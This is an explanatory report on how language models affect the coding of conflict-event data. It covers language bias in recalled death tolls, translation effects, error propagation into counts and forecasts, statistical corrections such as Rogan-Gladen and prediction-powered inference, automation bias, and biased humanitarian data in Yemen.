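Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested the recall of past attacks by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from UCDP's records, and asked the model how many people died in each. Each question gave the attacker, date and place, such as the Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. They asked about the Israeli airstrikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish ones in Turkish and Kurdish, repeating each question 50 times in each language.

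GPT-3.5's death estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, plus or minus 11 percentage points, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, plus or minus 12. These figures leave out evasive answers, in which the model denied that the attack had happened or described a different one. It gave 50 evasive answers in Hebrew and seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. Many of the Turkish ones described 13 Turkish citizens whom the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, had killed in a cave.

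The lower estimates were not necessarily less accurate. The researchers found that death tolls for the Israeli airstrikes in Arabic news reports were close to UCDP's. GPT-3.5's estimates were higher than these, even when it answered in Hebrew. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that the model confused these airstrikes with deadlier, better-known ones or with running totals. Such attacks probably get more coverage in the language of the people attacked. For the Turkish airstrikes, a lack of press coverage may have mattered more, since the researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50.

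GPT-3.5 was given no report to read, so these results don't measure extraction. An analyst can't use the 34% figure to correct death tolls that a model extracted from Hebrew news.

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten airstrikes from each conflict and found differences in the same direction. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat with 2026 models. The closest later study, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), measured how far GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half favouring Russia's position and half Ukraine's. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages.

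Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The three models averaged −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. They leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts, so current models still give different answers in different languages. But the statements were about blame, sanctions and territory, so the results can't show whether recalled death tolls still differ.

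### When reports in two languages disagree

The language of a question could affect a model's answer even when the model has reports to read. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) describes a test for this. The model receives two documents, one in English and one in another language, which sometimes contradict each other, and answers the same question in each language. The documents stay the same, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the language of the question.

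The language of the documents can also affect a model's choices. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models contradictory texts in two languages and counted how often they chose the same text in both orders. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, chose the Russian text in this way 22 times, and the Chinese, English, German and Turkish texts between 120 and 172 times each. Most of the other models also tended to reject the Russian text, but one from Cohere chose it more often than the German or Turkish one.

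Two sides in a conflict may report the same attack in different languages. If a Russian report gives eight deaths and an English one gives 13, a model might choose 13 because of the language rather than the quality of the source. UCDP's method of recording low, best and high estimates offers some protection. A project could also have the model extract a figure from each report separately, then apply a written rule for choosing between them.

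### Translating first or reading the original

A project can translate every report into English before coding it, or let the model read the original. *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) set up experiments to compare these options, using English sentences, Arabic sentences and the same Arabic sentences after machine translation. The researchers labeled the Arabic text by running a dictionary-based program on matching English sentences and copying its answers, including any mistakes.

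In recent tests, translation helped some models much more than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two models on checking claims against supplied evidence, which was either in the original language or machine-translated into English.

| Model and original language | Accuracy in the original | Accuracy after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Romanian | 18% | 51% |
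| Llama, Greek | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen, Romanian | 34% | 43% |
| Qwen, Greek | 47% | 51% |

Llama scored 80% on material originally in English, so translating Romanian closed only about half of the gap. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. Qwen gained little from translating Greek, and a model that reads a language well might gain nothing from translation or do worse.

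Having a model process reports in their original language can work even when its training examples are all in English. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a study of news about economic policy, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English articles and tested it on the same articles in other languages. The model did best in English and Spanish and worst in languages such as Tigrinya and Khmer. Even in those languages, it beat a word-counting program run on the English originals.

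LEMONADE suggests that training examples in several languages help more than examples in English alone. Aya scored 64.0% overall after training on the 4,593 English articles, but 68.2% after training on about 2,100 articles drawn at random from all the languages. Some of the gain may come from learning which groups and event types are common in each country, since these appear more often in local-language articles. Semnani and colleagues did not test whether English translations of those articles would have helped as much.

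*PolERo* (2026), a study of evasive answers by Romanian politicians, recommends that researchers working in a new language first test existing language models with a few examples. If the models do badly, researchers can translate labelled data from another language and train a smaller model on it. If they have at least 3,000 labelled examples in the new language and a suitable model already trained on that language, training the model on those examples is a strong option.

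None of the recent studies compared the two methods on reports of political violence, where one word can change the recorded death toll. The Arabic word *asharat* literally means "tens", but translators often write "dozens" or "scores". UCDP codes "dozens" as 24 deaths and "scores" as 40. Its coders also count at least one death for "killed and injured" but none for "killed or injured". They count no deaths for "neutralized" unless the context shows that it means "killed". If a translator replaces it with "killed", coders who see only the translation can't make that judgment.

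Translation can also affect how serious a report seems. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) machine-translated crisis messages into several languages and asked Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to rate their urgency. For some messages, the rating ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. The published examples were the four with the most varied ratings, so they don't show how common such large differences are.

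A direct comparison would give current models the same conflict reports in the original language and in translation, then check the output against labels from coders who read the originals. It would need to score names, numbers and event types separately, because translation might make a sentence easier for a model to process but garble the name of an armed group. Until someone runs this test in a project's languages, keeping the original beside the translation at least lets a reviewer check both.

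### Training data labelled by local practitioners

Knowing a language is not always enough to understand what people mean. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic expression meaning "the wonderful ones" that had come to be used for ethnic hate speech in Sudan. Even a native speaker who had not followed the online conversation could take it as neutral.

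Six peacebuilding practitioners in Kenya and five in Sudan helped the project build classifiers for social media posts. The Kenyans chose to look for polarization, such as dehumanizing language and calls to violence, and the Sudanese chose hate speech. At least three people labelled each post independently. The others then reviewed any post marked as harmful, and the group discussed the cases they disagreed on most. The team fine-tuned BERT-type models on these labels and compared them with existing models.

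| Test | Locally trained model: macro-F1 | Best existing model: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, hate speech | 0.673 | 0.606 |
| Kenya, polarization | 0.606 | 0.635 |

The Sudanese model found 39% of the hateful posts, compared with 26% for the best existing model, and the posts it flagged were more often hateful. The Kenyan model found only ten of the 64 polarizing posts in its test, while an existing model found 21 but raised more false alarms. The Kenyan model was trained on 5,653 posts, but only 70 were polarizing, so it had far fewer examples to learn from than the Sudanese model, which had 349.

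Cheboi and colleagues conclude that local participation improved the models, but their results support this only for Sudan, and even there the cause is uncertain. The new model learned from Sudanese posts as well as Sudanese labels, while the existing ones had learned from other Arabic text. The practitioners who labelled the training posts also labelled the test posts, which favours a model trained on their judgements. A better test would train a second model on the same Sudanese posts, labelled by outsiders who speak Arabic, and have other local experts judge both models' answers.

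The work was also hard on some of the Sudanese practitioners, who were reading about atrocities in their own country soon after they happened. They doubted that anyone so close to the war could label posts without bias. Cheboi and colleagues expect that changes in language could make a classifier out of date within months, so a project would need to keep paying local experts after the first model is finished.

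These classifiers detect harmful language, not attacks, so their results don't transfer directly to event coding. The same kind of local knowledge could still help with event coding, particularly in keeping a list of armed groups, their nicknames and their splits. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same new reports with and without a list that local experts had updated that month, and counting how many groups it identified correctly each time.

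## How coding errors change counts and forecasts

Warning systems rarely use event records one at a time. They add them up by place and month, and the errors add up too. For any place and period:

recorded events = true events × chance of being reported × recall + false events

Here, recall means the share of reported attacks that a coder or model finds. False events include duplicates and attacks that never happened.

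Suppose 100 attacks happen near cities in one month and another 100 in the countryside. The table leaves out false events.

| | True attacks | Reported | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near cities | 100 | 90 (90%) | 85.5 (95% of 90) |
| Countryside | 100 | 50 (50%) | 35 (70% of 50) |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 120.5 |

The cities look 2.4 times as violent as the countryside, although both had the same number of attacks. Uneven reporting alone would make them look 1.8 times as violent, and the model's uneven recall raises the ratio to 2.4. A model with perfect recall would add 19.5 attacks to the total, but the 60 that nobody reported would still be missing.

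A gap in recall can appear even if the model reads every article equally well, because some attacks are covered by more articles than others. If a model has a 70% chance of recognising an attack in each article about it, and its errors are independent, it will find 70% of attacks covered by one article, 91% of those covered by two and 97% of those covered by three. More articles also make it more likely that the model will record the same attack twice, so duplicates too may be most common near cities.

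### When an error creates a false trend

A constant error can leave a trend intact. If a dataset always captures 60% of attacks, a rise from 100 attacks to 120 appears as a rise from 60 to 72, and both are 20% increases. A constant number of false events makes percentage changes look smaller. If the dataset also includes 20 false events in each period, the same rise appears as 80 to 92, or 15%.

Errors distort trends when the error rate changes. If the share of rural attacks that are reported rises from 50% to 60%, the model finds 42 attacks instead of 35, a 20% increase even though the violence hasn't changed. Updating the model can have the same effect.

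National totals can mislead even if every error rate stays fixed. Suppose fighting moves out of the cities, so that monthly attacks fall from 100 to 50 near cities and rise from 100 to 180 in the countryside. The true total rises by 15%, from 200 to 230. If the model finds 85.5% of attacks near cities but only 35% of those in the countryside, the recorded total falls by 12%, from 120.5 to 105.75. Separate totals would show the right direction in each area.

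Growth in the number of news stories can also create a false upward trend in event counts. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting study that used ICEWS, describes exponential growth in the number of stories used to build the dataset as one of the main problems with machine-coded events. If a model codes 1% of irrelevant articles as attacks, an increase from 10,000 irrelevant articles to 20,000 adds 100 false attacks.

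### Events that never happened

False events can distort explanations of violence as well as event counts. Fritz, Mehrl and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *All that glitters is not gold*, using relational event models, which estimate how often each pair of groups fights based on facts such as their past clashes and shared sponsors. The standard model treats every record as real. Fritz and colleagues added a second process that generates false events at the same rate for every pair, and estimated how likely each record was to have come from it.

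In 1,000 simulations of 40 actors, about 5% of events were false. One factor had a true effect of 2.0. The standard model estimated it at 1.56 on average, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 0.3% of the simulations. The new model's estimate averaged 1.98, and its interval contained the true value in 95% of them. A small share of false events biased the standard model this much because they were spread evenly across all 780 pairs of actors, while real events were concentrated in certain pairs. Each false clash between two groups with no reason to fight lowers the standard model's estimate of how much such reasons matter.

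The correction made little difference to real data. Among 4,362 clashes that ACLED recorded in Syria in 2017 and 2018, the model classed about 50, or 1%, as false, and the main findings held. This is reassuring about scattered errors, but not about propaganda. If an army invents a victory over its usual enemy, the model will probably class it as true because the record looks like any other clash between them. The result also can't be extended to every machine-coded dataset, since Fritz and colleagues cite older studies in which more than 60% of machine-coded events were false.

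An event that only a model recorded may still be real. For *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025), six research assistants listed the main events between pairs of countries in a given year. They listed 2.95 events on average, while the model listed 4.28. They had limited time to search, so they may have missed some of the extra events. People and the model agreed closely on events that both had recorded, which suggests that much of the difference came from deciding what to include. Most of these events were diplomatic, but conflict coders also have to decide which events to include.

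### Events that appear late

The latest weeks in a conflict dataset are incomplete. Razakason and colleagues measured this by downloading ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noting when each African event first appeared. The first download had 445 events for the week beginning 17 June, but by 24 December the count for that week had risen to 870. Comparing the initial count with an earlier, complete week of 870 events would have shown a false drop of almost half.

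More than half of the events appeared in the data within two weeks, and about 84% within 20 weeks. Some of the last to appear came in large batches, including 3,901 old events in South Sudan that ACLED added from one source on a single day. The researchers removed the largest batches, then modelled the chance that an event not yet in the data would be added in a given week.

Protests appeared in the data soonest, while battles and violence against civilians took longest. Battles were slow only after the model adjusted for differences between countries. They look fast in the raw figures, possibly because many happen in countries that ACLED covers quickly. Deadlier events appeared sooner. The weekly rate at which events entered the data was about 19% higher in democracies than in closed autocracies, and about 19% lower in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair,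 than in closed ones.

Small attacks are still missing from the data for the latest weeks, so protests make up too large a share of events and the average death toll per event is probably too high.

In Cameroon, events close to the capital and very far from it entered the data sooner than those in between, while in Sudan distance made almost no difference. Events in Sudan tended to enter within five weeks or after more than 15, whereas in Cameroon the chance of entering peaked around week 13.

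Surprisingly, delays were longer where journalists censored themselves less. Razakason and colleagues suggest that heavy self-censorship keeps some events out of the news entirely. An event that never appears has no measured delay, so a country's delays can seem short because its most difficult cases are missing.

### Estimating what has not arrived yet

Nowcasting means estimating the present from incomplete data. Epidemiologists used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case reports arrived days or weeks late. In its simplest form:

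estimated final count = events recorded so far ÷ share usually recorded by this point

If earlier weeks had reached half of their final total at the same age, 445 recorded events would imply a final total of 890. This estimate depends on using the right share. In this example, two countries usually have equal numbers of events, but violence has just surged in the one with slower reporting.

| | Recorded so far | Share usually recorded by now | Estimated final count |
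|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 80% | 75 |
| Country B | 40 | 25% | 160 |
| Both, estimated separately | 100 | | 235 |
| Both, using one average share | 100 | 52.5% | 190 |

Using the average share misses 45 events, all because of the country where violence is rising. Razakason and colleagues recommend building a nowcasting model as the next step and expect it to need different delay patterns for different countries.

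A project would also have to save regular copies of the dataset. ACLED updates a record's timestamp whenever someone edits the record, so the final file does not show when an event first appeared.

Nowcasting recovers only events that will eventually be reported. It also relies on future reporting delays resembling past ones. If fighting closes the office of a local monitoring group, its reports may stop, and the estimate will be too low just as the violence gets worse.

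### Would faster coding help everywhere?

A reporting delay consists of the time before anyone publishes or shares a report and the time from then until the dataset team codes it. Language models can shorten only the second part. If people take 13 days to code a report and a model takes one, the total delay falls by 12 days.

| | Attack to first report | Total delay with human coding | Total delay with machine coding |
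|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in a city | 1 day | 14 days | 2 days |
| Attack in a remote village | 42 days | 55 days | 43 days |

Machine coding shortens both delays by 12 days, which is 86% of the city attack's delay and 22% of the village attack's. A week after the attacks, the human-coded dataset contains neither of them and the machine-coded dataset contains only the city attack. Faster coding would make the data for the latest weeks more complete, but it could also increase the share of urban attacks in them.

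The benefit would be spread more evenly if the slowest reports were late because they were waiting for a coder, perhaps because few of the team's researchers read the language. Razakason and colleagues did not separate the time spent waiting for a coder from the time sources took to release their reports. The large batches suggest that sources cause some of the delay, since a group that hands over a year of records at once creates long delays no matter how fast anyone codes them. ACLED could separate the two by storing the date of each event's earliest source alongside the date the event first appeared in the dataset.

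Switching to faster coding would also make any nowcasting model already in use overestimate recent events. If a project used to record 50 of every 100 events in the first week and now records 80, the model would still divide by the old share and estimate 160 events (80 ÷ 0.5). Violence would appear to have risen 60% until the project had collected enough new data to update the delay pattern.

### Errors in a forecast's inputs

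Late data also limit forecasts. Hegre and colleagues report that teams in the VIEWS challenge received data up to April 2024 and had to forecast deaths from July onwards. A war that began in May would not have appeared in their inputs.

Conflict forecasts depend heavily on past violence. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) lists the usual inputs: deaths in earlier months, how often violence has occurred, the time since the last conflict, and violence in neighbouring areas. Models built on this history are the best available for small grid squares.

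A single coding error can affect several inputs to a forecast. If a language model records an attack that never happened in a quiet grid square, the time since the last conflict there resets to zero. If the forecasting model also uses violence in the eight surrounding squares, the error changes the inputs for nine squares, and may do so for months. Because 99% of the monthly totals for grid squares are zero, even rare false attacks can make up a large share of the recorded violence. In 1,000 such totals, about ten would be above zero. If false attacks appeared in 0.5% of the other 990, they would add about five more, and about a third of the squares that appeared violent would have been peaceful.

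Missing attacks are harder to notice because the records used to train and test a forecast usually miss the same kinds of attacks. In the opening example, a model trained on the recorded events predicts that the countryside is less than half as violent as the cities. If the next month's records have the same skew, the forecast scores well. That score measures how well it predicts recorded violence, which can differ from actual violence.

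Changing coders partway through a dataset can also distort forecasts. Suppose a forecasting model learns from human-coded data in which 10 recorded attacks a month usually precede a major escalation. A language model that catches attacks the human coders would have missed might record 14 in an ordinary month, and the forecast would rise even though violence had not. VIEWS already has a milder version of this problem, because teams in the challenge had UCDP's final data for earlier years but its provisional data for early 2024.

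The most direct test would replace human-coded events with machine-coded ones and measure how the forecasts change. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022), one of two studies that come close to this, added GDELT's machine-coded events to the VIEWS data, keeping one copy of each event to limit duplicates. The human-coded history stayed in the model, so the study can't show how well GDELT would replace it.

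Croicu and von der Maase trained two language models, Mistral 7B and DeBERTa, to predict directly from news text whether violence between two warring parties would escalate, ease or stay level. Their method beat models that used only conflict history. But they relied on UCDP's human-coded records to label the training texts, and tested the method on the 25 pairs of opponents that appeared most often in the news. The results therefore support adding text to forecasts more than dropping human coders, and may not apply to wars that get little coverage.

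To test properly how replacing human-coded data with machine-coded data changes forecasts, researchers would train the same forecasting method once on each history and score both versions on the same later deaths. A third version would train on human-coded data but use machine-coded events for the latest months, as a team short of time might do. Researchers should report the results for cities and remote areas separately, and check at least some of them against a source that does not depend on the news.

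### Correcting a count with the Rogan-Gladen formula

A project can correct for some of a model's errors without finding each one. Experts code a random sample of reports, for example 500 reports checked for violence against civilians, without seeing the model's answers. The project then uses the differences between the experts' codes and the model's to adjust the total.

| | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
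|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Model: no | 9 | 430 | 439 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The model alone codes another 10,000 reports from the same month and flags 1,200 of them (12%). In the sample, its recall is 0.80 (36 ÷ 45) and its specificity, the share of irrelevant reports that it rejects, is 0.945 (430 ÷ 455).

The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978, uses these two rates to estimate the true share. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it from the two ways a report can get flagged:

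flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.12 + 0.945 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.945 − 1), or about 0.087. The corrected count is roughly 870 reports instead of 1,200. The formula would also remove the false 22% rise in the earlier example of a silent model update, if the project remeasured recall and specificity after the update.

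The formula still works if the share of relevant reports changes, as it would in an escalation. In tests for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), its average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points when that share shifted, while a competing method was off by as much as 14 points.

This correction works only if recall and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. In the opening example, the model finds 86% of all reported attacks (120.5 of 140). After the fighting moves to the countryside, it finds only 78% (105.75 of 135). Correcting the new count with the old recall gives 123 reported attacks, 12 too few. Using separate rates for cities and the countryside would fix this, but estimating them requires checking more reports.

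The correction also fails if a model is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors are greatly magnified. It can't help if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the checker found no defects but people confirmed 23. The formula's estimate was zero or below.

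### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, skips recall and specificity. It takes the model's share in the large set and subtracts the amount by which the model overshot the experts in the sample:

true share = model's share in the large set − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

In the example, the model flagged 12.2% of the sample and the experts flagged 9%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Subtracting that from the model's 12% rate in the large set gives an estimate of 8.8%. The method can correct for any kind of bias in the model, but its basic form requires the sample to come from the same population of reports as the large set, so a sample from a quiet month may not correct the count for a violent one.

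If the model is inaccurate, the result can be less certain than an estimate from the experts' sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model a weight, λ:

true share = experts' share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the large set − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and with a weight of 0 the model has no effect on the estimate. The best weight in the example is about 0.54. The table compares the four estimates, with approximate 95% margins of error.

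| Method | Estimated share | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | 9.0% | ±2.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.7% | ±3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.8% | ±2.4 |
| PPI++ | 8.9% | ±1.9 |

In this case, a project would do better to ignore the model than to use Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. PPI++ is clearly the best method here, about as precise as having experts code 840 reports instead of 500. It saves a useful but modest amount of expert coding because the model makes many mistakes. A more accurate model would save more.

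If the project treated the model's labels as correct, the uncorrected figure of 12% would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 points. It would look far more certain than the four estimates in the table, although it lies outside the 95% range of each.

### Correcting comparisons between places

Analysts often study patterns as well as totals, such as whether attacks on civilians are more common near a border. Coding errors that vary with distance to the border can create or hide such a pattern. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated an analysis based on labels that were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

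Their solution, design-based supervised learning, gives every report an adjusted label:

adjusted label = prediction + (checked ÷ chance of being checked) × (expert's label − prediction)

"Checked" is 1 if an expert coded the report and 0 if not, so an unchecked report keeps its prediction. Suppose experts check one report in 20, and the prediction for a certain kind of report is 0.3. If an expert codes one of these reports as an attack on civilians, its adjusted label is 0.3 + 20 × 0.7, or 14.3. If the expert codes it as something else, the label is 0.3 − 20 × 0.3, or −5.7. These numbers don't make sense for a single report because each checked report also represents 19 unchecked ones. If half of these reports describe attacks on civilians, the adjusted labels average 0.5 across checked and unchecked reports, even though the predictions were 0.3. Analysts then use the adjusted labels in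 an ordinary regression.

A project can check some reports at a higher rate than others, as long as it knows each report's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. To learn more about where the model is weakest, it could check one in five reports from remote districts and one in 50 from the capital.

In one of the tests by Egami and colleagues, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. Confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true share of misinformation 0.6% of the time, compared with 96% with the correction and 100 expert labels.

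The method assumes that all the texts are available before the experts choose their sample. A monitoring project gets new reports every week, so it would have to keep checking new samples. The method also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this second assumption by having ordinary coders label the sample and a senior expert review a random part of it. In their experiments, when the ordinary coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed labels. The expert must also review some reports on which the coders agree, because coders can make the same mistake.

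All these methods correct labels on reports, but ten reports may describe one attack, so the methods don't correct the number of attacks. To correct that number, experts would need to choose districts and weeks at random, list all the attacks described in every available report, and compare their list with the model's.

### Why a checked sample can't find unreported attacks

In the opening example, a perfect check would show that the model finds 95% of reported attacks near cities and 70% in the countryside. Dividing the model's counts by these rates raises them from 85.5 to 90 near cities and from 35 to 50 in the countryside. The corrected total is 140, while the true total is 200, and the countryside still appears to have just over half as many attacks as the cities.

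The other 60 attacks have no reports for an expert to check. Design-based supervised learning requires every item to have some chance of entering the sample, and an unreported attack has none. Articles that a keyword search discards before the experts choose their sample also have no chance, but a project can fix that by sampling from the unfiltered articles. Checking more reports makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate will converge on 140, the number of reported attacks.

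To estimate the 200 actual attacks from the 140 reported, a project needs to know the chance that an attack gets reported, which requires a much fuller record than the news. Vesco and colleagues give the example of the *Kosovo Memory Book*, which lists nearly all the deaths in the Kosovo conflict of 1998–2000. If such a record showed that 90% of urban attacks and 50% of rural ones were reported, the project could divide the 90 reported urban attacks by 0.9 and the 50 reported rural attacks by 0.5 to get 100 in each area. Few wars have a record that complete, and compiling one usually takes years. Using Kosovo's rates for a current war would assume that journalists can reach, and choose to cover, the same share of its attacks.

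## Errors that matter in humanitarian and security decisions

An error in conflict data does harm when it leads someone to act or to see no need to act. The amount of harm depends on the decision and on whether anyone checks the data first.

### Where software already does part of the work

ACLED lists the United Nations, the World Bank, governments, humanitarian organisations and insurance underwriters among those who trust its data. The list identifies users, but not the decisions that depend on the data. ACLED also says that researchers code its dataset and that AI cannot replicate it.

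Software does help those researchers. In *Assessing Challenges*, Tom Hart (2025), ACLED's head of global data collection, described programs that collect text from selected sources and tag events automatically. One set of ACLED tags marks events that targeted or damaged energy, health, education or housing in Ukraine. Simple keyword rules can produce such tags, so the tags do not prove that ACLED uses a language model. According to Högbladh, people also compile UCDP's monthly data, with automatic help in retrieving, filtering and validating it.

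GTD's trial of GPT-4o-mini was a pilot. The University of Maryland's Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center reports that its two main aims were to shorten the time between an attack and its appearance in the database and to cut costs.

Staff already routinely use language models at a later step, to summarise information for decision-makers. ACCORD, a unit of the Austrian Red Cross, gathers information on asylum seekers' home countries. According to *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, by master's students Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, ACCORD uses a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT to draft summaries for its database. Staff check the summaries and have found invented details in some of them. ACCORD also plans to have AI pick out relevant articles from large volumes of news, which would give a model some influence over which attacks asylum officials read about.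 The paper also cites a 2025 survey in which about 70% of aid workers used AI tools every week, while fewer than 25% of organisations had a formal AI policy.

Armed forces use AI closer to the point of decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven relies on computer vision and other machine learning, so its use is not evidence that any army picks targets from machine-coded news reports. ACLED's *Content Usage Terms* (2025) ban any use of its data that may harm or target a person or group, which would rule out using the data to pick targets.

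### How people handle a machine's advice

Most of these organisations rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two ways automation bias can make this check fail. In an error of commission, an analyst acts on wrong output, for example by passing on an invented death toll. In an error of omission, an analyst fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for example by ignoring a district where the map shows no attacks.

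The evidence that people defer to machines is mixed. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* warns that analysts defer to algorithms even when local reporting contradicts them, and cites Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on public-sector decisions. But their experiments give this warning little support. The participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and the researchers found no sign that the participants followed it more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. However, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

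*‘Just like I thought’* tested how police officers in the Netherlands used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. If conflict analysts behave the same way, they will catch a model's surprising mistakes and miss those that fit their expectations. For example, they would easily accept a label that wrongly blames a massacre on a group known for massacres.

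Knowledge of AI also seems to affect automation bias, but more knowledge does not steadily reduce it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context, with help from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Giving staff a chatbot and an hour of training may therefore move them from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

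Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers suggest that military training helps, but the comparison can't prove it because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

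More accurate software can make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 records, and a wary reviewer catches 60 of them. A better model makes only 50, but the reviewer trusts it and catches 10. In both cases, 40 mistakes reach the dataset.

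Distrusting a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer and shot the aircraft down. Telling staff to be suspicious of machines is therefore not enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving cars, airliners and air defence systems, and recommends changing training, software design and procedures together.

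### Biased data in the Yemen response

The best field evidence on how biased data affect aid comes from Yemen. For *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management* (2023), Paulus, de Vries and colleagues interviewed 20 people from aid organisations and five from donor agencies in early 2021, and analysed 47 reports and datasets. They asked interviewees about problems with data in general, avoiding the word "bias" so as not to prompt the answer, and found four kinds of bias.

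| Bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Authorities, donors and agency leaders want certain figures | One interviewee described reworking figures 17 times because donors or agency leaders disliked them |
| Accessibility | Fighting and refused permits keep survey teams out | In one displacement dataset, staff could verify only 16% of the numbers |
| Topical | Authorities or communities reject some questions | Many surveys could not ask about sexual violence or the recruitment of children |
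| Sampling | Surveys reach an unrepresentative group | Men made up 87% of the people questioned in one assessment |

Accessibility bias had the clearest link to decisions about aid. Donors and aid organisations use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a standard system for ranking areas by hunger, to help decide where to send emergency food. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The challenges of humanitarian information and analysis* notes that famine analysis in Yemen relied almost entirely on the IPC. But the IPC map that Paulus and colleagues examined was blank for the most densely populated areas. Most of these were in the north, where the Houthi movement was in control or there was fighting. One interviewee said that the areas assessed that year held only about 30% of the population.

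Manipulated data had a more direct effect in Yemen. In June 2019, the UN World Food Programme halted food deliveries to hundreds of thousands of people in parts of the country after accusing one of the warring parties of adding its own people to the lists of those entitled to food. Hungry people who had no part in the fraud also lost food.

Paulus and colleagues found that biases like these can sustain themselves. Donors wanted evidence before funding work on problems such as child recruitment, but organisations needed money to collect that evidence, so they had no data and the problem looked too small to fund.

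The same thing can happen with attacks. Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks a year, and an agency has nine monitors who can each record ten. If it sends six monitors to one district and three to the other, they will record 60 attacks in the first and 30 in the second. If the agency then assigns next year's monitors in proportion to recorded attacks, it will again send six and three. This split will appear correct every year, even though the districts have the same number of attacks.

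The study covers surveys more than event records, and Paulus and colleagues did not measure how much aid went to the wrong places. They interviewed only English speakers and read only English documents. But one of those documents, ACLED's account of its methods in Yemen, describes similar obstacles. ACLED warns that scarce or one-sided reporting can produce very different death tolls for the same event. Paulus and colleagues expect machine learning to reinforce such biases, although they did not test this.

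Better data would not necessarily have changed the decisions. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises*, which examines Darfur, Yemen and Ethiopia, argues that political and organisational factors often influence humanitarian decisions more than data do. It also identifies how poor data are interpreted as a separate weakness. An agency may be warned that the map is incomplete and still treat a blank area as safe.

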